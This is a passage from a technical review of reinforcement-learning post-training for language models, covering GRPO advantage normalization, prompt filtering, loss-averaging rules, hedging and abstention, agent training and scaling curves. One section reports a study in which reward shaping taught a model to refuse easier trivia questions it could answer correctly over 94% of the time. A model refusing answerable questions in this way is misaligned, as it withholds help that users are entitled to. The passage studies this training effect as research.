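They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps. On held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while accuracy on a single attempt fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The runs updated only a small add-on with 2.6 million parameters, so the model had less capacity to do well on every prompt than it would in full training. The pass@8 weights are also much more uneven than GRPO's, at 3.8 for a success rate of 0.1, 0.06 for 0.5 and less than a millionth for 0.9. Training therefore does almost nothing to maintain performance on prompts that the model already solves. The experiment shows that prompt weights can reduce single-attempt accuracy, but not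 that GRPO's weights do.

Some prompts have no answer that is always right, so the success rate on them cannot converge to 100%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) considers a model that forecasts the probability of a random event. The spread of rewards in a group depends on whether the event happens, so spread normalization divides by a different number in each case. As a result, the two outcomes no longer count in proportion to how often they occur.

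### Choosing the transform on purpose

Once the advantages determine the transform, developers can start from the transform they want. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a recipe for any smooth function $F$ of the success rate, which is to multiply GRPO's advantages by

$$F'(\hat p)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct responses in the group. They also use the recipe in reverse. Prioritized sampling, a technique from the language model Kimi 1.5 that favours hard problems, is roughly equivalent to multiplying GRPO's updates by $1-\hat p$. The resulting multiplier is 10 at a success rate of 0.01, 1 at 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.9, which removes GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts.

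*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm. Its method, MaxRL, divides advantages by the group's mean reward rather than by its standard deviation. With 1 correct response in 16, the correct one gets an advantage of 15 and each wrong one gets −1, compared with 3.9 and −0.26 under GRPO. In the notation of Bay and Yearick, the factor in front of the update becomes the share of wrong responses, which is 0.94 with 1 correct response, 0.5 with 8 and 0.06 with 15.

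The paper's case for the logarithm is that it is the standard objective when a model learns from labelled examples, where training maximises the log-probability of the right label. It also shows how the logarithm relates to repeated attempts:

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Plain REINFORCE keeps only the first term, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With groups of $G$ responses, MaxRL keeps the first $G-1$ terms, so larger groups change MaxRL's objective as well as reducing noise. *RL2ML* (2026) extends this to a family of objectives between plain reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood.

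Davis and Recht doubt that the logarithm deserves this status. They point out that the objective is a true likelihood only when a prompt has a single correct answer, and they compare the usual case to classification with several acceptable labels. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* ignores the reasoning that leads to an answer, so a mathematics problem with one numerical solution has a single correct label. This case for calling the objective a likelihood is weaker for tasks such as writing a program, where many different outputs are correct.

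The experiments are stronger evidence than the analogy, and they bear directly on the claim that all transforms lead to the same solution. In one, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by guessing labels and receiving a reward for correct guesses. Its initial success rate was very low. Plain REINFORCE made almost no progress even with many guesses per image, while MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training as the number of guesses grew. The two methods have the same ideal solution in theory, but only MaxRL made substantial progress towards it in the available time.

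In another experiment, a model with about 3 million parameters learned to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 responses per maze beat plain mean subtraction with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. On the word problems of GSM8K, the ranking depended on when training stopped. A 360-million-parameter model trained with the older methods reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, sooner than with MaxRL, but MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and finished higher.

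The experiments on larger models used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 1,000 steps on the Polaris problems with 16 responses per prompt. Across four mathematics tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts and had a larger advantage on repeated attempts. In seven of eight comparisons it improved pass@k over both the untrained model and GRPO, and it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k.

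GRPO and plain mean subtraction also drove the success rates of individual prompts towards 0 or 1, whereas MaxRL kept them spread over a broad range. This matches the example with two methods, in which optimising GRPO's transform gives up success on the smaller group of prompts and optimising the logarithm does not. The paper conjectures that another cause may be GRPO's extra weight on very easy prompts, which could make the model's output less varied.

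These results look better than those of Barakat and colleagues, whose weights also favoured hard prompts but lowered single-attempt accuracy. The difference may come from how the weights fall as prompts get easier. MaxRL's multiplier never drops below 1, so prompts with a 90% success rate still affect training, whereas pass@8 gives them almost no weight. Barakat and colleagues also started with a different model, which already solved 70% of the test problems at the first attempt.

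Short runs may not show any difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* also tested division by the group mean in its 80-step runs, and concluded that none of its normalization choices mattered much at that scale.

### Skipping and retiring prompts

Developers also change the weight of prompts by deciding which ones to train on. The mildest step is to drop groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. This preserves the relative weights of the remaining prompts in a batch but changes the size of the update. Under prompt averaging, if 20 of 48 prompts give no signal, averaging over the other 28 makes the update 1.7 times as large. Replacing the dropped groups with new prompts, as *DAPO* does, keeps the number of useful prompts steady but requires more sampling. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, this was the fastest method per update but had to sample 3.5 times as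 many groups.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that only about 20% of prompts gave any signal when small models learned to call software tools. The useful prompts also changed during training, so the paper argues against choosing them once in advance.

Stricter filters do change the objective, because they set the weight of some informative prompts to zero:

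- *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a filter that keeps prompts with observed success between 25% and 75%. Its filtered training outperformed plain GRPO with fewer than half as many updates.
- *ReNCE* (2026) keeps prompts for which at least half the responses are wrong, provided that at least one is correct. It permanently removes prompts above 80% success.
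- Khatri and colleagues permanently removed prompts once their success rate reached 90%. In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the accuracy that they projected for very long training.
- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, train on the prompts whose estimated success rate is closest to 50%. Their method scored up to 29.1% higher than GRPO on AIME in relative terms, but it also uses a different loss.

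A filter that keeps only prompts with mid-range success rates will rarely keep very hard ones. With groups of 16, a prompt with a 5% success rate would pass the 25% threshold less than 1% of the time. MaxRL instead trains hardest on such a prompt whenever the model samples a correct answer. The filter favours prompts near 50% because they give the most signal per sampled response, while MaxRL's logarithm gives more weight to each gain on a hard prompt. Both approaches reduce the influence of prompts the model has nearly mastered, whereas GRPO's transform increases it.

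Focusing on the middle may mostly speed up learning. *Prompt replay* (2026) gave priority to prompts near 50% and reached high accuracy sooner than the baseline, but the baseline eventually caught up. One would expect this from Davis and Recht's argument if the model had enough capacity and time. Permanently removing easy prompts is also risky, because the program would not detect it if the model later forgot how to solve them. Khatri and colleagues justify removal by observing that prompts that become easy typically stay easy.

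### Prompts and tasks with long answers

Loss aggregation also affects how much each prompt counts, because token averaging over a batch gives more weight to prompts with longer responses. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of mathematics problems with 10,000-token answers, chat questions with 500-token answers and tool calls with 100-token answers. The mathematics problems then get 94% of the weight, the chat questions 5% and the tool calls 1%. Prompt averaging would give each type a third of the weight.

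Prompt averaging does not treat the three success rates equally, though it may seem the fairer division. It divides each prompt's gradient by the length of its answers, so a small gain in success on a tool call counts about 100 times as much as the same gain on a mathematics problem. Token averaging over a large batch does not rescale prompts this way. If the advantages are not normalized, it therefore stays close to the objective of plain REINFORCE, even though long answers get most of the weight.

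Training that stays close to that objective can still improve performance on some tasks more than on others. Long responses tend to have larger gradients, and the task with the largest gradients can dominate updates to the shared parameters. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) sampled several tasks with equal probability and still found that some had consistently larger gradients. The paper argues that this biases training towards those tasks. Lowering the learning rate to keep those tasks stable would leave the rest undertrained. Length is only one of several possible causes of the imbalance, so switching to prompt averaging would not necessarily remove it.

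Hard prompts tend to produce long responses, so token averaging gives them extra weight for their length on top of what they get from spread normalization. Prompt averaging divides by length, which offsets some of that extra weight.

### How a tiny length penalty becomes a large one

Spread normalization can also magnify a small preference for short answers in the reward, which Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) call the normalization-amplification problem in *Learning When to Think*. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. If the reward depends only on correctness, each response gets a 1 and the group contributes nothing. A penalty of one millionth of a point per token changes the rewards to 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9997 and 0.9996, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation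 then gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the model gets about as strong a push to save a few hundred tokens on a solved problem as to solve an unsolved one. Making the penalty ten times smaller would barely change this, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. The push weakens only when the standard deviation becomes as small as the constant added to it in the denominator. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the largest advantage in the all-correct group would be 0.00015, compared with 0.5 in the mixed group.

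This mostly affects prompts that the model already answers correctly. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference in their rewards accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the penalty stays tiny. As training proceeds, more groups contain only correct answers, and a growing share of the update goes to shortening answers. Filtering by accuracy, as *DAPO* does, would still remove these groups, but filtering out groups with identical rewards would not, because the penalty makes their rewards differ.

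Kassenaar and colleagues ran into the problem while training a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to choose between answering at once, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. Their reward shrinks with each token in the two shorter modes. They subtracted the mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so that small differences in reward stayed small. They also used token averaging, because sequence averaging would have given weaker gradients to tokens in the long mode, which is used for the hardest problems. Averaged over three runs, response length on MATH-500 fell by 41% after training, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

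## Do averaging rules affect hedging and other habits besides length?

The effect of an averaging rule depends on response length, so the rule could in principle affect any habit that makes responses longer or shorter. One such habit is hedging, which means qualifying an answer, expressing doubt or offering several candidate answers instead of committing to one. No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying the averaging rule and counting the hedges.

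### How a hedge can dilute a penalty

If the 300-token wrong answer from the four-response example gains 60 tokens of qualification, the checker still gives it a 0. Under sequence averaging, the response weight stays at 0.25 but is spread over 360 tokens, so the token weight falls by a sixth, from 0.00083 to 0.00069. Under token averaging over a large batch, the token weight hardly changes and the response weight grows by a fifth.

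Training still penalizes the hedged wrong answer, but under sequence averaging it penalizes the shorter answer without the hedge more. This rule follows advantage divided by length, which is −0.0028 with the hedge and −0.0033 without it.

In a correct answer, the same hedge lowers the score. Adding 60 tokens to the 100-token solution reduces it from 0.01 to 0.006. The overall effect therefore depends on where the model hedges. Suppose the model has written $T$ tokens and can either stop or add a hedge of $h$ tokens. Judging by the text so far, the answer is correct with probability $c$, while the success rate on the prompt is $p$. If the baseline equals $p$ and there is no spread normalization, the hedge changes the average score by

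$$(c-p)\left(\frac1{T+h}-\frac1T\right)$$

The second bracket is negative, so the change is positive when $c$ is below $p$. Sequence averaging therefore encourages hedging when an attempt is going worse than usual for that prompt and discourages it when the attempt is going better. Under constant division, the change is zero in both cases.

This would not teach a model to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. The rule would discourage hedging an answer that has a 10% chance of being right on a prompt with a 5% success rate, but encourage hedging an answer that has a 90% chance on a prompt with a 95% success rate.

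A model that hedged every answer would probably learn to hedge less. In the four-response example, adding 60 tokens to every response lowers the correct answers' scores by 0.0020 on average and raises the wrong answers' scores by only 0.0003, because the correct answers are shorter.

Extra tokens dilute the penalty whether or not they express doubt. Sixty tokens spent restating the question dilute it as much as sixty tokens of hedging. A single "probably" changes the token weight of a 300-token answer by only 0.3%, so if sequence averaging encourages hedging, it encourages long caveats, repeated checks and lists of alternatives.

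A plain "I don't know" is affected in the opposite way because it is short. Suppose it takes 5 tokens and the checker gives it a 0, the same as a wrong answer. With an advantage of −1, its score under sequence averaging is −0.2, sixty times as bad as the 300-token wrong answer's. The same rule could therefore make a model wordier about its doubts and less willing to abstain. If the reward instead puts abstaining above the group's average, dividing by so few tokens strengthens the encouragement to abstain.

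### Hedging that comes from the reward

Grading can discourage abstention independently of the averaging rule. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A common remedy is to give 0 for abstaining and subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 82% for a penalty of 4.5. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a method of this kind, TruthRL, that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a separate reward for abstaining.

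Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, come closest to testing whether GRPO's arithmetic affects abstention. They show that spread normalization can cancel the penalty. Suppose a model abstains so often that a group of 16 contains only one answer. Whatever the size of that answer's reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of

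$$\operatorname{sign}(r)\sqrt{G-1}$$

or 3.9 in size for a group of 16. A correct answer worth 1 then gets +3.9, and a wrong answer worth −4.5 gets −3.9. The model learns as if the penalty were 1, so training encourages it to answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right, instead of 82%.

Che and colleagues confirmed this by enumerating the possible groups and by training a four-parameter decision layer on a fixed signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B. When answers were rare enough, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect. These results are good evidence that a normalization step can change how willing a model is to abstain. But they used an algorithm without spread normalization when they trained the full model, and they left division by length out of their analysis.

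In the full training runs, the reward alone strongly affected abstention. The model could answer or refuse short trivia questions, and most of the training questions were so hard that refusing earned more reward on average than answering. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering a set of easier questions fell from 100% to below 1%, although the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer them. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%, which indicates that the model had learned to refuse on the hard questions and carried the habit over to easier ones.

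The reward also affects a model's unstated confidence. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on mathematics problems and used a small network to estimate its confidence from its internal state. After ordinary GRPO, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over five mathematics sets grew from 10.1 to 13.0 percentage points. When they added a reward for being more confident in promising partial solutions than in unpromising ones, the gap was 9.1 points and accuracy was nearly the same (61.8% against 62.1%).

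### Self-checking phrases

The closest observational evidence on expressions of doubt is about phrases such as "wait" and "let me check again". Liu and colleagues selected questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected on its own work in at least one of eight attempts, then sampled 100 responses to each. For nearly half of these questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Reflection may still have helped the model explore during training, since the study compared only finished responses. The study also did not vary the averaging rule, so it cannot show where the reflection came from.

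In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs whose base models almost never wrote it. In 17 of them, the word stayed below one use per 20,000 tokens, even though accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. Models mostly acquired the word before reinforcement learning, from worked reasoning in their training data.

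The base version of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, already wrote "wait", a sign of self-checking, about five times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 1.58 times that level after 400 steps of the developers' own training recipe, but fell to 0.81 times that level after 400 steps of the GRPO recipe that Kou and colleagues used. The details of reinforcement learning can therefore increase or reduce self-checking, but this comparison was between whole recipes, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the averaging rule.

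A training recipe can even remove the habit. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", which raised the word's rate to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Responses also became much shorter, partly because almost half had been hitting the length limit. But the word still nearly disappeared when the researchers raised the limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192.

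Shorter responses don't necessarily contain less reflection. *Long Chain-of-Thought Compression via Fine-Grained Group Policy Optimization* (2026) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" per hundred tokens. Its variant of GRPO shortened reasoning but kept most of the self-reflection.

The same word can also come to mean something different. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and checked whether OLMo-3 reacted. Over the developers' full training run, the share of errors followed by "wait" rose from 47.1% to 73.7%, and the share of correct steps followed by it rose from 19.9% to 25.4%. The trained model caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, so counting the word would combine the two.

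### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would start from a model that already hedges, since reinforcement learning rarely adds phrases that a model does not already use. Researchers could fine-tune one copy to include 60-token hedges and another to include 60-token neutral passages, such as restatements of the question. In both copies, the added text should be more common in wrong answers than in correct ones because, according to the formula above, training would otherwise do little to encourage it.

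They would then train each copy with sequence averaging, token averaging over the batch and constant division. They would keep the prompts, checker and number of updates the same and turn spread normalization off. Each combination would need several random seeds, and its own learning rate so that a rule does not look different only because it takes larger steps.

Measuring any effect on hedging would require counting hedges separately in correct and wrong answers to a fixed set of test questions, both per response and per 1,000 tokens. A pooled count could miss a rise in one group that is offset by a fall in the other. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) offers a list of phrases to count, including "probably", "I suspect" and "it is unclear", but also "approximately" and "often", which need not express doubt in a mathematical solution. Lists of candidate answers and outright abstentions would need separate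 counts.

Human annotators should also label a sample. In a small check by Kou and colleagues, an AI judge found that the share of sentences revising earlier work fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during training, while human experts found that it rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their keyword list because it produced too many false positives, and they combined the list with an AI judge to catch errors that either method would make alone.

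If dividing by length encourages hedging, sequence averaging should leave more hedges in wrong answers and fewer in correct ones than constant division does, and the neutral passages should show the same pattern. If hedges changed and neutral passages did not, dilution alone could not explain the change in hedging. Repeating the runs with a reward that gives credit for abstaining would show how the averaging rule and the grading interact.

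### Listing fewer objects

*Falcon Perception-HD* directly compares averaging rules for one habit other than hedging, which is listing too few objects in crowded images. It predicted that sequence averaging would encourage this habit, but its argument holds only for some responses. The reward subtracts 1 point for each missed object and 0.3 points for each false one, so a response that stops early usually scores below its group's average. Sequence averaging penalises the tokens of such a short, low-scoring response more heavily, which discourages stopping early.

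The bias towards short lists arises among the better responses. Suppose a nearly complete list of 1,500 tokens has an advantage of 1.0 and a less complete one of 1,200 tokens has 0.9. Dividing by length gives 0.00067 and 0.00075, so the less complete list scores higher.

The developers trained the model with each rule and kept spread normalization in both runs. The table shows F1 scores, which fall when the model misses objects and when it reports false ones:

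| Objects in the image | Before reinforcement learning | Sequence averaging | Constant division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| 100–200 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| 200–300 | 67.4 | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| More than 300 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 69.8 |

Constant division scores much higher on the most crowded images, as the developers predicted. But sequence averaging scores higher in the other three rows. Its lead is 4.2 points on images with 200 to 300 objects, where the developers' argument should also apply. The released model, which also used constant division, scored 79.5 and 77.3 in the last two rows, so other differences between runs can change these scores almost as much as the averaging rule does.

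F1 also does not directly measure how many objects the model lists. The argument refers to responses of more than 30,000 tokens, but the implementation details give a limit of 1,856 generated tokens. The experiment makes an effect on very long lists plausible, but it does not show that sequence averaging generally makes the model list fewer objects.

Another experiment in *Falcon Perception-HD* comes closer to abstention. Before listing anything, the model writes a marker for either "object found" or "no object found". The developers trained only on images that contained the requested object, then measured how well the marker matched the truth on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Ordinary training lowered the score from 59.6 to 38.8 because the model began marking absent objects as found. When the developers excluded the marker token from the loss, the score rose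 to 62.2.

This changes a single token weight rather than comparing averaging rules, but it shows that token weights can affect whether a model admits it found nothing. The developers say that training reinforced the "found" marker in every response, regardless of reward. That explanation seems incomplete, because if all responses in a group start with the same token, their advantages cancel under constant division. Occasional responses with the other marker would have scored badly, which could explain the drift.

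Under sequence averaging, the advantages would not cancel even without such responses. In the four-response example, the weighted advantages on a shared first token add up to +0.0021 because the correct answers are shorter. The rule would then reinforce whatever opening the responses shared.

### Agents that act over many turns

An agent alternates between writing and acting, so its work on a task consists of many separate outputs. The whole record, called a trajectory, can vary in length because the agent writes more in each turn or because it takes more turns. Wang and colleagues compared token averaging over the batch with sequence averaging in *ARLArena*, using models with about 4 billion parameters. The first three rows below show success rates, and the last two show the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts:

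| Task | Token averaging | Sequence averaging |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| WebShop (finding products in a simulated shop) | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| AIME, with tools | 50.0% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 30.8% | 21.6% |

The paper reports that sequence averaging lowers the overall average from 46.2 to 39.2, but these averages combine percentages with game scores on other scales. Over the first three tasks, the average success rate falls only from 68.0% to 64.2%, and ALFWorld shows a clear gain. The paper concludes that loss aggregation has a limited effect, which is hard to reconcile with the large drops on Sokoban and AIME.

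Wang and colleagues suggest that mathematics suffers most because its responses vary most in length. The starting model may also matter, since they used a base model for mathematics and a model already fine-tuned on successful interactions for the other tasks. Nohara and colleagues likewise found that sequence averaging worked badly on a base model and well on one with more training.

In this study, a "sequence" is a single turn, because the program splits each trajectory into turns before computing the loss. If a successful trajectory has 5 turns and a failed one has 30, with 200 tokens in every turn, both rules give the failed trajectory six times the weight of the successful one. The comparison therefore tests the effect of differences in turn length, and provides little evidence about the effect of differences in the number of turns.

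The unit over which the loss is averaged could affect an agent's habits. Averaging within each turn weakens the per-token penalty when an agent deliberates at length before a bad action, but each extra turn adds to the weight of the failure. Averaging over the whole trajectory would also weaken the per-token penalty on failures that last many turns, much as sequence averaging does for long wrong answers. Success rates alone cannot show whether agents learn to deliberate longer before bad actions or to prolong failed attempts.

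A different experiment in *ARLArena* links the weights of failed turns to whether agents keep using the required action format. Two variants of GRPO with looser clipping learned quickly, then collapsed after about 130 steps, and the agents largely stopped writing actions in that format. Wang and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to failed turns that the current model had become much less likely to write. Setting the weight of those turns to zero raised success on ALFWorld from 54.4% to 78.9% for one variant and from 25.2% to 76.9% for the other.

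## Does the choice still matter in long training runs, and is one rule best?

In long training runs, the averaging rule seems to affect how fast a model improves more than how good it eventually becomes. Most of the evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs. Findings from shorter runs differ on which rule is best, and many of the reported gaps are no larger than those between repeated runs of the same recipe.

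A method that leads after a few hundred steps can fall behind later, so Khatri and colleagues compared whole training curves instead of scores at a single point. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and held out 1,000 problems. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate on those problems, which is the average share of correct answers over 16 responses to each. Then they fitted a curve that rises and levels off:

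$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. For ScaleRL, the recipe they settled on, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.92. On that curve, a run makes 90% of its possible gain in 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% in 16,000. With a higher $B$, it would reach those percentages sooner, but the ceiling would be the same.

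The ceiling is extrapolated, but the extrapolation is fairly reliable for stable runs. In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half followed that curve closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data.

The fits exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or roughly 1,000 steps, because early progress follows a different pattern. Most other comparisons of averaging rules last 1,000 steps or fewer, so they stop about where the fitted curves begin, although batch sizes differ.

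### One study, two results

Khatri and colleagues tested the averaging rule twice. They first ran a recipe close to GRPO for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours with sequence averaging, prompt averaging and token averaging over the batch. Prompt averaging reached the highest ceiling, so they adopted it. Later they started from the finished ScaleRL recipe and reverted one component at a time, running each version for 16,000 GPU-hours (about eight days on their 80 GPUs). With sequence averaging restored, the ceiling was within 0.02 of those in the other runs. In their summary, they follow this second test and list loss aggregation among the details that mainly change efficiency.

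They use an error margin of 0.02 because three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. Ceilings within that margin count as tied, so the long runs show no difference in ceiling between sequence averaging and prompt averaging.

The margin comes from the stable final recipe, so it is probably too narrow for the first test. The early recipe tended to break down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many responses hit the length limit. Its fitted ceilings could also be erratic. When Khatri and colleagues raised the upper clipping setting from 0.26 to 0.27, the ceiling fell from 0.530 to 0.480. Such a small change seems unlikely to do that much lasting damage, so a modest lead for prompt averaging in the same kind of run is weak evidence.

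Both results may also be right, because a component that matters in a shaky recipe can matter very little in a solid one. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early recipe, but removing this change from ScaleRL made little difference. The same could be true of the averaging rule. Khatri and colleagues keep such components even when they barely change the final score, because they make training more robust.

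The evidence on efficiency is also weak. The unmodified recipe was the most efficient, but Khatri and colleagues say it is difficult to put an error margin on $B$. Fitting the 100,000-hour run over different ranges gives values of $B$ from 1.56 to 1.70. Runs that split the same batch into more or fewer responses per prompt gave values from 1.92 to 2.44, although the paper describes those curves as essentially unchanged.

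A real difference in $B$ can have a modest effect in practice. Replacing ScaleRL's loss function with the one from *DAPO* lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the run with the *DAPO* loss would need about 16% more compute to make 90% of its gain.

Only sequence averaging was tested in a 16,000-hour run, so there is no run of that length for token averaging over the batch, the rule that many projects now use.

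The scaling study also provides little evidence about style, because it measured pass rates. Two models can solve the same share of problems while one writes twice as much as the other. The study therefore doesn't rule out the difference described in *What Broke & Why*, where two runs differ only in the line of code that averages the loss, yet one drifts towards concise answers and the other learns to ramble.

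It also limited length directly. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the program inserted a sentence saying that time was up, and the model had to give its final answer. This cut short the very long wrong answers on which the averaging rules differ most. A comparison without the interruptions could find a larger effect on both pass rates and length.

### Base models and aligned models

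*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* draws a simpler conclusion from its runs with Qwen3-8B. It recommends token averaging for base models and sequence averaging for aligned ones.

Each run trained on 5,000 mathematics problems of a given difficulty, with 1,024 responses per batch and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The tests covered six sets of problems. Token averaging's lead on the base model was clearest when the training problems were hard.

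Sequence averaging leads on the aligned model by only a small margin. In the paper's baseline runs, further training raised the accuracy of aligned models by only about two percentage points, so a better rule could add little, though a bad one could still do harm. The shaded bands around the curves show how much a single run fluctuated, not how much a second run might have differed from it.

*Part I* suggests that aligned models already reason in a stable way, so giving all tokens equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful. Runaway responses could be another reason token averaging doesn't help these models. As training of instruction-tuned models went on, a growing share of the responses that hit the length limit were repeating themselves without stopping. Such responses usually earn no reward, and token averaging gives them more weight than shorter ones. The paper tested a filter for overlong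 responses, but not whether the filter changes which averaging rule works best.

### Bias against noise

Dividing by response length biases the average update but lowers the variance (noise) of each update. In *ΔL Normalization* (the first version of the *VL Norm* paper), He, Luo and colleagues looked for a rule that avoids both bias and high variance.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient from response $i$, summed over its tokens, and $x_i$ the multiplier that the rule gives it. He and colleagues assume that the responses are independent, that every $g_i$ is an estimate of the same true gradient, and that its variance is $V T_i$, where $V$ is the variance from one token. The combined update $\sum_i x_i g_i$ then has a variance of

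$$V\sum_i T_i\,x_i^2$$

The multipliers must add up to $1/C$ to keep the average update at a fixed size. For that total, the variance is smallest when $T_i x_i$ is the same for every response, so each multiplier must be proportional to $1/T_i$. Scientists use the same principle when they combine measurements from several instruments and give less weight to the less precise ones.

The published formula adds a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

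$$x_i=\frac1C\cdot\frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j T_j^{-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is constant division, and at $\alpha=1$ it has the least noise. For the four-response example, the shares of the total multiplier are as follows, with the noise relative to the size of the update in the last column:

| $\alpha$ | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 400 tokens | Wrong, 300 tokens | Wrong, 1,200 tokens | Relative noise |
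|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 21% | 24% | 12% | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 51% | 18% | 23% | 8% | 7.9 |
| 1 | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% | 7.7 |

Going halfway, to $\alpha=0.5$, already removes about four fifths of the avoidable noise.

He et al. call every row unbiased because they treat response lengths as fixed. In practice, a higher $\alpha$ reduces noise but increases the bias toward short correct answers and long wrong ones.

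They tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using Countdown and a mixture of mathematics problems. All the runs in the table used spread normalization, so only the averaging rule differs. The figures are average accuracy at each run's best checkpoint:

| Task, model size, length limit | Sequence averaging | Token averaging, batch | Constant division | VL Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
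| Countdown, 3B, 3,072 | 81.1% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Countdown, 3B, 8,192 | 87.4% | 84.1% | 81.9% | 89.8% |
| Countdown, 7B, 3,072 | 82.7% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| Mathematics, 3B, 3,072 | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| Mathematics, 3B, 8,192 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| Mathematics, 7B, 3,072 | 57.3% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

VL Norm leads in five of the six rows. Among the older rules, sequence averaging always does best on Countdown, as expected from the noise argument. Models often ran past the length limit on that task, and under token averaging and constant division these overlong responses dominated the gradient. Entropy spiked in those runs, often with a sudden drop in accuracy. On mathematics, the entropy curves looked alike, and the three older rules finished within a point of one another.

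VL Norm's lead over sequence averaging is harder to explain. The Countdown runs used $\alpha=1$, and at that setting the two rules' updates for any one prompt differ only in size. He and colleagues argue that the size matters, because updates under sequence averaging shrink as responses get longer. Their sequence-averaging runs did improve quickly for about 300 steps and then slow down. But Adam, the optimiser that most projects use, largely cancels slow changes in gradient scale, so the two rules should perform about equally well.

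Chance may account for part of the gap. On Countdown, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.5%, 79.7% and 82.1% with $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The theory doesn't predict a dip in the middle, so single runs on this task may vary by two or three points. The choice of $\alpha$ also helped the method. The mathematics rows use $\alpha=0.75$, and at $\alpha=1$ the smaller model scored 50.6%, just below sequence averaging.

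The largest reported benefit came from combining VL Norm with other parts of *DAPO* on Countdown. The combination reached 86.6% at step 375, which *DAPO* reached at step 1,000, and it finished 4.6 points higher. The result comes from one model on one task, where runaway responses were a known problem.

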